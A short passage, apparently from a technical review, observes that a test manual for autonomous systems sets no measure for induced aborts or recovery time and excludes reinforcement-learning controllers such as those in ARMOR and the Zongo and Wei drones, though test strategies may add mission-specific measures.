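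The manual does not set a measure for induced aborts or for the time a system takes to recover from one. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, until the test methods mature. Both ARMOR and the drones of Zongo and Wei use such controllers. For the systems the manual covers, a test strategy must explain how it will derive additional measures suited to the mission, so a programme could already add induced aborts and recovery time.
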